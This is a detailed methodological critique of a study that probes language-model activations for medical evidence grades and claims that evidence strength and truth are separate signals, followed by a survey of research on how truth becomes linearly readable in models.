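Reading evidence strength from a bare claim is also different from weighing evidence in the prompt. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied the quality of the evidence behind them. This changed the models' choices by at most about 15 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 4.8 points, but they reversed completely when the two sources' track records were swapped. The change in quality was mild, since it only removed part of the label identifying what a report was about. Those models could use evidence in the prompt, whereas a model that reads only "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared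 with placebo" has to rely on whatever it learned about the research in training.

### Three claims and their labels

Tayebi Arasteh gave some claims a label for truth as well as an evidence grade. These three show how the two can come apart:

| Combination | Claim | Evidence grade | Truth label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and true | Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy | high | true |
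| Strong but false | Lockable containers for pesticides reduce self-poisoning (a summary of the overturned belief) | high | false |
| Weak but true | Statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in adults aged 40 to 75 with risk factors (shortened) | low | true |

The syphilis claim is the simplest. The task force gives this screening an A, meaning high certainty of a substantial benefit. (The text is only the name of a service, so "true" here means that the task force recommends it.)

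The pesticide claim is a medical reversal, which Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) define as an established practice that proves no better in randomized trials than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Their paper, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials in three leading journals, or 13%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 among 1,542 trials in cancer journals, or 4%.

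The pesticide trial tested lockable containers, which the World Health Organization had recommended. Researchers gave them to about 27,000 households in rural Sri Lanka and compared these with about 26,000 households that did not receive containers. The rate of self-poisoning was 293 per 100,000 with the containers and 318 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

However, official guidelines can recommend a practice without strong evidence. In another reversal, national guidelines had recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, despite a lack of trials in patients who had just had one. When researchers ran such a trial, 10% of patients with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. Herrera-Perez and colleagues point out that doctors adopt many practices on the basis of non-randomized studies or biological plausibility. Tayebi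 Arasteh nevertheless graded the apparent strength of the evidence before a reversal as "high" by default. A GRADE panel would probably have given the evidence for the stockings a lower grade.

The statin claim has the opposite problem. It was labeled "low" because of its C grade, but a C grade means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small. All seven of the study's weak-but-true claims are C recommendations, so none of them has weak evidence by the task force's definitions. A true claim that nobody has tested properly would be a better example, but such claims are hard to collect because it is difficult to know they are true without good research.

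### The corpus and the probe

Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 claims from six public sources without manual curation, and 20,611 of them have an evidence grade. The ungraded claims come from two collections based on clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh used one of these, Evidence Inference, to test grade against truth.

Nearly all the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically collects reports of randomized trials. The others come from the USPSTF, the reversals, and the Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF), which assesses programs such as asthma education in schools. Three grading schemes, plus the assumed grades for reversals, had to fit onto one scale:

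| Evidence grade | USPSTF | CPSTF | Trialstreamer | Reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A (12) | strong evidence (106) | – | 395 | 513 |
| Moderate | B (35) | sufficient evidence, or strength not given (68) | top quarter by score (4,970) | – | 5,073 |
| Low | C (7) | insufficient evidence (50) | middle half (9,945) | – | 10,002 |
| Very low | D or I (68) | – | bottom quarter (4,955) | – | 5,023 |

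The 22 publicly available models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general-purpose models, six had extra medical training, and four were reasoning-distilled models, which are trained on the written reasoning of other models. Tayebi Arasteh ran each claim through each model once and saved the last token's activation at every layer.

The probe was a logistic regression with four outputs, one probability for each grade. Tayebi Arasteh trained it on 14,425 claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer for each model, and tested it on a final 3,093. The four probabilities also give a single score:

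s = 1·p(very low) + 2·p(low) + 3·p(moderate) + 4·p(high)

If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2, slightly above "low".

AUROC needs two classes, so Tayebi Arasteh computed it once for each grade against the other three and averaged the four results. Each grade counts equally in this average, even though the test set has 1,501 "low" claims and 77 "high" ones.

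### What the probes recovered

The median AUROC across the 22 models was 0.718 (range 0.695 to 0.757). When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training, the median was 0.448, so the real probes had found something related to the labels. The single score also put claims roughly in order of their grades. Its rank correlation with the grades was statistically significant in every model, with a median of 0.372. AUROC rose over about the first third of a model's layers and then stayed level.

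Larger models did no better. The Qwen3 models come in six sizes with the same training recipe:

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.725 |
| Accuracy | 53.7% | 51.3% | 48.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Change in AUROC from adding activations to word counts | −0.020 | −0.035 | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.072 | −0.047 |

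The smallest model had the highest AUROC of all 22, whereas Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions transferred better in larger models. The reasoning-distilled models scored 0.022 lower than the others on average, and medical training had no reliable effect. If the probes were detecting medical knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter model with medical training should have scored higher than a general model with 0.6 billion parameters.

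Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' activations stay closer to the words of the input, while larger models transform them into something that a linear probe reads less easily. A more mundane explanation is overfitting. Qwen3-0.6B's activations have 1,024 numbers and the 14B model's have 5,120, so the larger model's probe had five times as many weights to fit from the same 14,425 claims. The harm from adding activations mostly grows with model size (last row of the table), which supports this explanation. But the number of weights can't be the only factor, because Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B's, and it still did slightly better (0.727 compared with 0.713).

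### Word counts do better

Tayebi Arasteh trained a text baseline on the same claims. It counted words and short sequences of words and letters, giving less weight to those that appear in many claims. Its AUROC was 0.789, higher than that of the probe for any of the 22 models. With this baseline as Garg's floor and a ceiling of 1, the median probe's share of the headroom is (0.718 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = −0.34.

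Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues pointed out that a probe can score below a text baseline and still contain information the baseline lacks. Tayebi Arasteh checked for this in three ways.

The first check trained a new classifier on the baseline's grade score and the activations together. AUROC fell in all 22 models, by 0.056 on average. The drop shows that the thousands of extra inputs made the classifier fit badly, since a well-fitted one could have ignored them and kept the baseline's AUROC of 0.789. The activations may still have contained useful information. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, or a smaller set of features taken from the activations would have made a fairer test.

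The second check measured how often each method correctly ordered pairs of claims with different grades. Word counts did better by 8 to 9 percentage points, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. Near-duplicates with different grades would have been the most informative pairs, because word counts can hardly separate them, but the corpus contained almost none.

The third check measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade after removing the part that word counts explain. It fell to 0.114. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not significant in any model, which is puzzling, because with 3,093 test claims a correlation of that size would normally be about six standard errors from zero. A small signal beyond the words may therefore remain. The remaining correlation could also be an artifact, since an imperfect text baseline leaves in some of the text's effect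 that a better one would remove.

The probes' AUROC was 0.113 higher than that of a classifier that used only a claim's length, its density of hedging words and how common its words are. Hedging alone therefore can't explain the result. When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested the probe within a single source, so that differences in style between sources could not help, the median AUROC was 0.599, only slightly above chance.

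Probes on activations can outperform text baselines on other properties, even when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, using 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the aspect that the wording was meant to disguise, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or on sentence embeddings from another model. A similar test for evidence strength would need strongly supported claims in tentative language and weakly supported ones in confident language.

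### Grades that came from word counts

Trialstreamer supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims (96%), so the results mostly depend on what its grades mean. The grades come from a score that estimates how likely a trial is to have a low risk of bias. Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020, *Trialstreamer*) built the score by training a logistic regression on trials that reviewers had already assessed by hand for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The regression predicts the reviewers' assessments from counts of single words and two- or three-word sequences in each trial's title and abstract.

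The grades are therefore the output of a word-count classifier. Tayebi Arasteh's claims are key findings that Trialstreamer extracted from the abstracts, so the text baseline had to reproduce that classifier's output from some of the same words. This gave it an advantage over the activations, which may not preserve the exact wording. The best achievable result is also below 1, perhaps well below, because a grade can depend on words elsewhere in the abstract. For instance, "double-blind" is more likely to appear in a description of the methods than in a key finding.

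The score is also an imperfect guide to the risk of bias. It ranks trials fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 against the reviewers' assessments. But when Marshall and colleagues used it to sort trials into two groups, only 44% of those it classified as low-risk were low-risk, and it identified only 46% of all the low-risk trials. It is better suited to ranking search results, which is what they built it for.

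Tayebi Arasteh then divided the scores into bands, because fixed thresholds would have put almost every trial in the same grade. The top quarter of trials are graded "moderate" and the bottom quarter "very low", whatever their actual quality. Two trials with nearly identical scores can fall on different sides of a boundary.

Even a perfect measure of bias would cover only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating, and it would apply to one trial rather than a body of evidence. Suppose a badly run trial reports that a measles vaccine prevents measles. Its key finding would be labeled "very low", although few medical claims have better support. A probe that perfectly read a model's extensive knowledge of vaccines would be marked wrong on this example.

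The remaining 4% of claims cause a different problem. Every "high" claim comes from a source other than Trialstreamer, and most are reversals, which have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims. The pesticide text ends by calling the trial "a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning". (The text also correctly reports that the containers did not work, so its "false" label applies to a belief that the text rejects.) A probe could identify such claims by their length or wording, regardless of how good the evidence was.

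The composition of the corpus shows how much this could matter. Imagine a probe that detects only whether a claim comes from Trialstreamer. No "high" claims do, and all but 228 of the 20,098 other claims do, so its AUROC for "high" would be 0.99. For the other three grades it would be between 0.51 and 0.53. The average is about 0.64, which is more than half of the way from chance to the reported 0.718. If a probe combined 0.99 on "high" with the within-source result of 0.599 on each of the other grades, its average would be

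(0.99 + 3 × 0.599) / 4 = 0.70

So most of the headline figure could come from recognizing the source and weakly predicting Trialstreamer's scores. Recognizing the source could also partly explain why the probes outperform length, hedging and word frequency.

### New grading schemes and new topics

A probe that had learned a general notion of evidence strength should work on claims that another organization graded. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading schemes and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 for shuffled labels. Removing the directions that best identified the source did not produce a stable improvement.

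This is good evidence that these particular probes did not learn anything general, but much weaker evidence that the models contain nothing general to find, because the three schemes label different things. An "insufficient evidence" finding is labeled "low" if it comes from the CPSTF and "very low" if it comes from the USPSTF. The USPSTF's "very low" group also includes 19 services graded D, for which the task force had moderate or high certainty of no net benefit. A probe that tracked certainty perfectly would rank these 19 well above the "insufficient evidence" findings in the same group, which would lower its score.

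The unequal sizes of the sources make the test even harder. Holding out Trialstreamer leaves only 346 claims for training. When the USPSTF is held out, 99% of the training claims come from Trialstreamer, so the test in effect checks whether a word-based score for bias predicts a panel's recommendations.

Transfer to new medical topics was somewhat better, with a median AUROC of 0.580 across models. Scores ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. According to Tayebi Arasteh, the highest scores occur on topics whose claims come from a single source with its own pattern of grades, because the probe can then score well by detecting the source alone.

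### Steering and flagging

In the steering test, Tayebi Arasteh fitted a direction that predicts the grade and added various positive and negative multiples of it to the activations of six models while they generated text. Tayebi Arasteh measured the certainty the models expressed from the probabilities they gave to words of certainty. Steering along the grade direction had a larger effect than steering along random directions in three models and a smaller one in the other three, and the average difference was not significant.

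Steering with Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, by contrast, could almost reverse a model's verdicts. But the two experiments are not equivalent, because Marks and Tegmark measured the model's judgment of the property they were steering, while Tayebi Arasteh measured expressed certainty, which does not have to track evidence strength even in a model that represents both. There is also no obvious reason why a direction that mostly reflects vocabulary and source would change how certain a model sounds.

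To test whether a probe could flag weakly supported claims for a person to check, Tayebi Arasteh combined "low" and "very low" into one class and trained a new probe to separate it from the other two grades. The median AUROC was 0.692, so a reviewer who checked the highest-scoring claims first would find more of the weakly graded ones than by checking at random. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that an ordinary text classifier does about as well, and such a classifier needs no access to a model's activations.

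The flag is less useful for judging individual claims. Its median accuracy was 70.6%, but 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims are in the weak class, so flagging every claim as weak would be 72.9% accurate. Its probabilities were also poor. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was between 0.2 and 0.3, where lower is better. Giving every claim a probability of 0.729 would score 0.729 × 0.271 = 0.198.

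Evidence strength can also be rated by assessing the research itself. Fierce Healthcare reported in July 2026 that OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, had launched a feature that rates the evidence behind its answers using a system based on GRADE. Such a system can account for newer studies and disagreement between trials, which a probe on a bare claim can detect only if the model learned about them in training.

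The main four-grade results have the same weakness as the flag. Tayebi Arasteh compares the probes' median accuracy of 47.0% with the 25% expected from random guessing and with the accuracy of the models' stated grades, which was no better than guessing. But only three of the 22 probes, those for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B, beat the 48.5% accuracy (1,501 of 3,093) of always answering "low".

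The ranking measures are stronger evidence, because always giving the same answer would yield an AUROC of 0.5 and no correlation. The AUROC of 0.718 and the rank correlation of 0.372 show that claims can be ranked from activations in roughly the order of their assigned grades. For 96% of the claims, the grade comes from an automated score for the risk of bias in a single trial.

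## Whether evidence strength and truth are separate signals

If well-supported claims are usually true, a probe for evidence strength might just be a truth probe under another name. Tayebi Arasteh argues that it is not, and concludes that models carry evidence strength and truth as distinct signals. The argument has four premises:

1. In the corpus as collected, grade and truth go together. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of labels from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is 0.614. A direction fitted to the grades also predicts truth, with an AUROC of 0.842.
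2. In a second set of claims, balanced to make grade and truth independent, the grade direction predicts truth at 0.504, which is chance.
3. A poor grade direction can't explain this, because probes still read the grade in the balanced set at 0.999.
4. In the balanced set, the grade and truth directions are at 90 degrees to each other, and the truth direction says almost nothing about grade (a rank correlation of 0.009).

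The reasoning works only if the balanced set varies both evidence strength and truth, and there are good reasons to doubt that it varies either.

### The association in the original corpus

Only 642 of the 20,611 graded claims have a definite truth label, and the figure of 0.614 comes from these:

| Evidence grade | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| High | 117 | 396 |
| Moderate | 102 | 1 |
| Low | 7 | 0 |
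| Very low | 0 | 19 |

The corpus includes 395 medical reversals, all labelled "high" and "false", which is why 77% of its high-grade claims are false. The association between high grades and falsity therefore reflects the choice of sources, not how often claims backed by good evidence are true.

A score that followed these grades exactly would rank a true claim above a false one in only 29% of pairs (counting ties as half), or 71% if the ranking were flipped. If the reported 0.842 comes from the same claims, the grade direction predicts truth better than the grades do, so it must also reflect something else, most likely the long and distinctive text of the reversals.

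### How the balanced set was built

To separate grade from truth, Tayebi Arasteh needed many more claims with weak evidence and a definite truth label. These claims came from Evidence Inference, a dataset that Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. To build it, doctors read reports of randomized trials and recorded whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference.

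Tayebi Arasteh turned each reported increase or decrease into one true claim and one false claim, producing 6,962 of each. For example, a trial found that vitamin A raised the level of iron in the blood, so "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" is labelled true, and the same sentence with "decreases" is labelled false.

Evidence Inference has no evidence grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned them by a rule that graded significant findings "low" and findings of no difference "very low". Tayebi Arasteh then combined these claims with the 642 above, kept equal numbers of true and false claims within each grade, up to 2,000 of each, and excluded grades with fewer than 50 true or 50 false claims. This removed "moderate", which had one false claim, and "very low", which had no true ones.

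| Evidence grade | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| High | 117: 105 findings on community programs and 12 on preventive services | 117: nearly all medical reversals |
| Low | 2,000: nearly all from Evidence Inference | 2,000: all from Evidence Inference |

### Grade or source?

In this set, a claim's source almost completely determines its grade. At least 3,993 of the 4,000 low-grade claims come from Evidence Inference, and none of the high-grade claims do. Searching for the phrases "significantly increases" and "significantly decreases" would sort the claims by grade almost perfectly.

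This explains the AUROC of 0.999, which would otherwise be very surprising given that the median probe reached only 0.718 on the full range of grades and 0.599 within a single source. Tayebi Arasteh accepts part of this point, and excludes comparisons of high and low grades among only true or only false claims because differences between sources make them trivially easy. But the 0.999 comes from the same comparison with true and false claims pooled, and Tayebi Arasteh uses it as evidence of "genuine separation".

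A direction that detects only the source would also predict truth no better than chance. Of all pairs of one true and one false claim in the balanced set, 89% consist of two low-grade claims. Nearly all of these claims come from Evidence Inference, so detecting the source doesn't help to order them. Another 10% pair a high-grade claim with a low-grade one. The high-grade claim is the true one in exactly half of these pairs, so a perfect source detector would order half of them correctly. The last 0.3% are pairs of high-grade claims, too few to matter. The expected AUROC is therefore about 0.5, whether or not the model has separate signals for evidence strength and truth.

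### Why the angle is 90 degrees

The right angle follows largely from the way the two directions were calculated. Tayebi Arasteh used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to find the grade direction w_g. The truth direction is a difference of means, w_t = μ_T − μ_F, where μ_T and μ_F are the mean activations of true and false claims. The regression predicts a claim's grade as w_g·h + b, so

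w_g·w_t = (w_g·μ_T + b) − (w_g·μ_F + b)

The right-hand side is the average predicted grade of the true claims minus the average predicted grade of the false ones. Balancing makes the actual averages equal. If the regression predicts the grades accurately, the predicted averages will be nearly equal too, which pushes w_g·w_t towards zero and the angle towards 90 degrees. Tayebi Arasteh learned the truth direction from Evidence Inference alone, but the argument still holds because all the true and false claims in that dataset are graded "low".

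The angle follows from the balancing and the accurate prediction of grades, so it is not independent evidence. The grades are easy to predict because the sources are easy to tell apart.

Even without this effect, we should expect an angle close to 90 degrees. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives the standard derivation. The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions is a sum of n products. Each product averages zero and has a variance of 1/n², so the sum has a variance of 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n. For n = 4,096, that is 1/64, or an angle of 89.1 degrees.

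In the original corpus, the grade and truth directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.012 and an angle of 89.3 degrees, about what two random directions would give. Yet one of them predicted the other's property at 0.842, so the angle can't be strong evidence that the two signals are separate. Tayebi Arasteh, however, takes it as a sign that they were separate all along and only looked connected because of the corpus.

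### What angles show about separateness

Two perpendicular directions can give identical scores. Suppose every activation has two equal numbers, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−3, −3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they give each activation the same score. This is possible because the relation between the scores depends on where the activations lie as well as on the directions. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) states the general result that the angle between two directions being perpendicular or not cannot be used to infer whether their scores are statistically independent.

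Perpendicular directions can also appear where the concepts are related or meaningless. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* re-examined an earlier finding that related categories, such as "animal" and "mammal", have a particular perpendicular arrangement in a language model's word vectors. Under the same method, which first rescales the vectors, joy and sadness were also roughly perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects were roughly perpendicular too.

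A single property can also have several directions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on three tasks. None was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

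Both papers take low cosines as evidence that models encode correctness differently for different tasks. That conclusion may be right, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* calls this kind of inference flawed and gives a clear counterexample. It reports five directions, each exactly perpendicular to the others and all fitted to the same labels. Every one of them separated true from false statements with high accuracy across all the kinds of truth and lying in the study. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show by itself that they encode different properties.

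The Mahalanobis cosine is a better guide to transfer between probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) confirmed this for more models and subjects. But no similarity measure makes a comparison valid if one of the directions detects the wrong thing.

### Does the truth direction detect truth?

A direction that detected nothing would also fail to predict grade, so the study needs to show that its truth direction predicts truth on new claims. It does not report a score for this. The closest result is for truth probes within the low-grade claims, which had a median AUROC of 0.585 across the 22 models (range 0.503 to 0.662).

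Tayebi Arasteh says that this result rests on 34 claims, which is odd because the balanced set has 4,000 low-grade claims. With 34 claims, split evenly between true and false, the standard error would be about 0.10, so the score of 0.585 would be within one standard error of chance. Scores were above chance in 18 of the 22 models, but all the models were given the same claims, so this is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

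Even if 0.585 is a real effect, it could come only from whether a claim says "increases" or "decreases". Tayebi Arasteh argues that the two claims in a pair differ only in the direction they assert, so a probe that tells them apart must be reading the trial's finding and not the wording. But trials report increases more often than decreases. Lehman and colleagues' dataset contains 3,239 significant increases and 2,428 significant decreases. If each finding is paired with its opposite, calling every "increases" claim true and every "decreases" claim false would be right 57% of the time and give an AUROC of 0.57. Tayebi Arasteh probably used the larger release that *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) describes, so the exact figure may differ.

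The models may also have been unable to determine the answers, even if their training data included a great deal of medical research. Each label records what one trial found for one outcome, and results often differ between outcomes in the same trial. In one example from Lehman and colleagues, infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but it significantly increased the use of painkillers. The evidence for a finding was in the article's abstract only 40.5% of the time.

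Probes for truth do much better on facts that models are likely to know, such as the locations of cities. The weak result here therefore shows only that these claims were a poor way to find a truth signal, not that the models lack one. Because the truth direction was so weak, finding no relation between it and grade is uninformative.

### The "strong but false" claims

The balanced set needs false high-grade claims, and nearly all of these are reversals. Tayebi Arasteh describes each reversal as stating what doctors believed before the trial, but the one about lockable pesticide containers correctly reports that the containers did not work.

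A probe that tracked truth perfectly should therefore score that text as true, which the study would count as an error. The same problem affects most of the reversals, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues wrote the summaries to explain which practice had failed and usually reported the negative result.

Like the compression stockings, the reversal on giving vitamin A to newborn babies in Ghana has a doubtful "high" grade. The vitamin did not reduce deaths in the trial, but even before the trial, the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation. The claim is therefore labelled as strongly supported and false, although it is a true report about a practice whose evidence was never strong.

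If we relabelled all the reversals as true, almost every high-grade claim would be true, and grade and truth would no longer be independent. A direction that detects only the source would then rank the high-grade claims above the false low-grade ones, and its expected AUROC for predicting truth would rise from 0.50 to about 0.55. More importantly, without false high-grade claims, we couldn't use the set to test what happens when strong evidence supports a false claim.

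### What the study concedes

Tayebi Arasteh recognized several of these problems and learned the truth direction from Evidence Inference alone to avoid detecting the source instead of truth. There was no similar precaution for the grade direction. The study also excludes the comparison of true and false claims at the high grade, because it would actually compare community programs with reversals.

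That leaves the finding about truth within the low-grade claims, which Tayebi Arasteh calls the "load-bearing result". In the list of limitations, Tayebi Arasteh accepts that this group is small and covers only weak evidence, and that better data would need many more claims that are strongly supported but false or weakly supported but true. These substantial limitations don't fit well with the study's conclusion that evidence strength "proved to be" distinct from factual correctness.

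The grade probes probably aren't just detecting truth, because most of the grades they learned come from an automated score for a trial's risk of bias, which is a poor indicator of whether the trial's finding is true. But this argument is based only on the labels, so it doesn't establish that the models have separate internal signals for evidence strength and truth.

### A test that would settle it

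Researchers could build a better test by taking all the claims from one source that grades the evidence for each outcome, such as a collection of systematic reviews that use GRADE. For each outcome, they would write the finding and its opposite in the same template, as with vitamin A. This would produce true and false claims about both well-studied and poorly studied questions, without changing the source or style. Researchers would also have to match the treatments and outcomes closely enough that a text baseline could predict neither truth nor evidence strength.

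This slightly changes what evidence strength means. Research does not support the false claim in a pair, so the grade would describe how much good evidence bears on the question, which is closer to Keynes's idea of weight. The alternative is to use false claims that research once supported, but their evidence is out of date. The trials behind the reversals appeared between 2003 and 2017, before the 22 models were trained, so a model that had learned the earlier research should also have learned that the practices failed.

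Researchers would then keep only claims that the model judges correctly across several phrasings. Claims that are true but weakly supported would be the hardest to find, because a model learns whether a treatment works largely from the same research that determines the evidence grade. The best candidates may be practices that nearly all doctors accept but few trials have tested.

With such a set, a truth probe trained on well-studied claims should also work on poorly studied ones, and a grade probe trained on true claims should also work on false ones. Each probe should predict its own property well and the other property no better than chance. If the model had only a single signal for how plausible a claim is, the grade probe would tend to score true claims higher than false ones with the same grade.

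Researchers could also check whether the signals are separate by deleting everything linearly readable about truth and seeing whether a probe could still predict the evidence grade. They would then do the reverse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used this method to separate different kinds of truth. After deletion, selected probes dropped to chance on the kinds of statement the researchers had targeted but still scored perfectly on their own kinds.

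## How unstated properties come to be in activations

Nobody tells a language model which sentences in its training text are true, or which medical claims rest on good research. Pretraining only rewards the model for predicting the next token, yet probes can recover such properties from its activations. There are four main explanations:

- *Word cues.* The wording of the input gives the property away, and the activations preserve the wording.
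- *Prediction.* Tracking the property helps the model predict later text, so training favors it.
- *By-product.* The model has no use for the property, but its activations preserve so much about the input that a probe can find it anyway.
- *Decision.* The property is something the model is about to do, such as refuse to answer, so its activations must already differ.

More than one of these can be true of the same property. They lead to different expectations, though none of these is a strict test:

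| Explanation | Layers | Model size | Transfer | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word cues | Readable early | Little or no gain from size | Fails when the vocabulary changes | No specific effect |
| Prediction | Readable once the model has recalled the relevant facts | Better in models that have learned more | Works across subjects | Changes what the model predicts next |
| By-product | Readable at any layer, sometimes even in untrained models | Better with longer vectors | Works where new inputs resemble the old ones | No specific effect |
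| Decision | Strongest near the output | Depends more on training than on size | Works wherever the same decision comes up | Changes the decision |

### Why tracking truth could improve prediction

People who make one false claim often make another. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

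Their evidence from real text is thin. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Only 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly not having happened, but two events from the same article were both marked that way about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record what an article reports, not whether the article is right. For example, an accurate report that a ceasefire did not hold mentions an event that did not happen but makes no false claim.

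To make the incentive precise, the toy model uses training examples of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise.

A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the alternatives. A model that checks the first pair against memory can be certain after a correct pair and spread its probability evenly after an incorrect one. If there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss, the penalty that training minimizes, by

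saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit per prediction of a second attribute. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, because false pairs are rare.

### How one layer can separate true from false

In the simplest version of the model, each subject and attribute has its own coordinate, and attention just averages the tokens so far. Training then leads the layer to make two kinds of change:

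- For a subject such as France, it adds the expected attribute, Paris, and subtracts France.
- For an attribute such as Paris, it adds the matching subject, France, and subtracts Paris.

If all these changes are equally strong, they cancel for a true pair but not for a false one:

- "France Paris" gives (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.
- "France Rome" gives (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which leaves four terms.

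The false pair therefore produces a longer vector. No linear probe can use this difference yet, because the leftover terms point in different directions for different pairs. Every vector also has an entry of 1 that marks the token's position. Layer normalization then divides each vector by its length. If the changes all have a strength of 1 before averaging, the vector at the attribute has length √2 for a true pair and √3 for a false one. After the division, the position entry is 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate the two kinds of pair with a threshold of 0.64.

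Normalization also makes the prediction of the second attribute more confident after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves larger differences between scores. The step that makes truth linearly readable therefore also lowers the loss.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model in full, including its attention and token vectors, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, and it then predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after false pairs.

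The encoding never appeared when every training example was true. One example in a thousand with random attributes was enough to produce it, though more slowly. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, such as sentences about where people work, went through the same two phases.

### Checks on pretrained models

Llama-3-8B behaves roughly as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones. Steering towards "true" at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. But a model that just continues the pattern in its prompt would also do worse after false sentences, so this doesn't show that co-occurrence in the training text created the truth direction.

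Ravfogel and colleagues also tested copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. They gave each copy a series of statements and measured how often it completed the last one correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the earlier statements were true, and how much more uncertain (measured by entropy) the model was after false ones.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Added uncertainty after false statements |
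|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

They see some resemblance to the two phases here, because the added uncertainty keeps growing after memorization has slowed. But most of the rise in AUROC happened while the model was still memorizing, whereas the toy model had finished memorizing long before. They suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Real models may therefore have the same incentive as the toy model, though they apparently use a different mechanism.

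"Truth" in the toy model means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. A real model trained this way could just as well learn what people commonly say. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this with a prompt containing obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims were common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury is longer than its year". During pretraining, the model alternated between tracking what is true and what sounds true, with no steady improvement.

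### Truthful and untruthful speakers

A model could also improve its predictions by working out what kind of source a text comes from. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, and that models learn to represent these sources as a group, called a persona. On this view, a model can connect truthful sources on medicine with truthful sources on history even though no source is reliable about everything.

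Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A linear probe on the question alone, before the model had answered, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. They think the probe detected the question's style or false assumptions, so word cues are a plausible explanation for this result.

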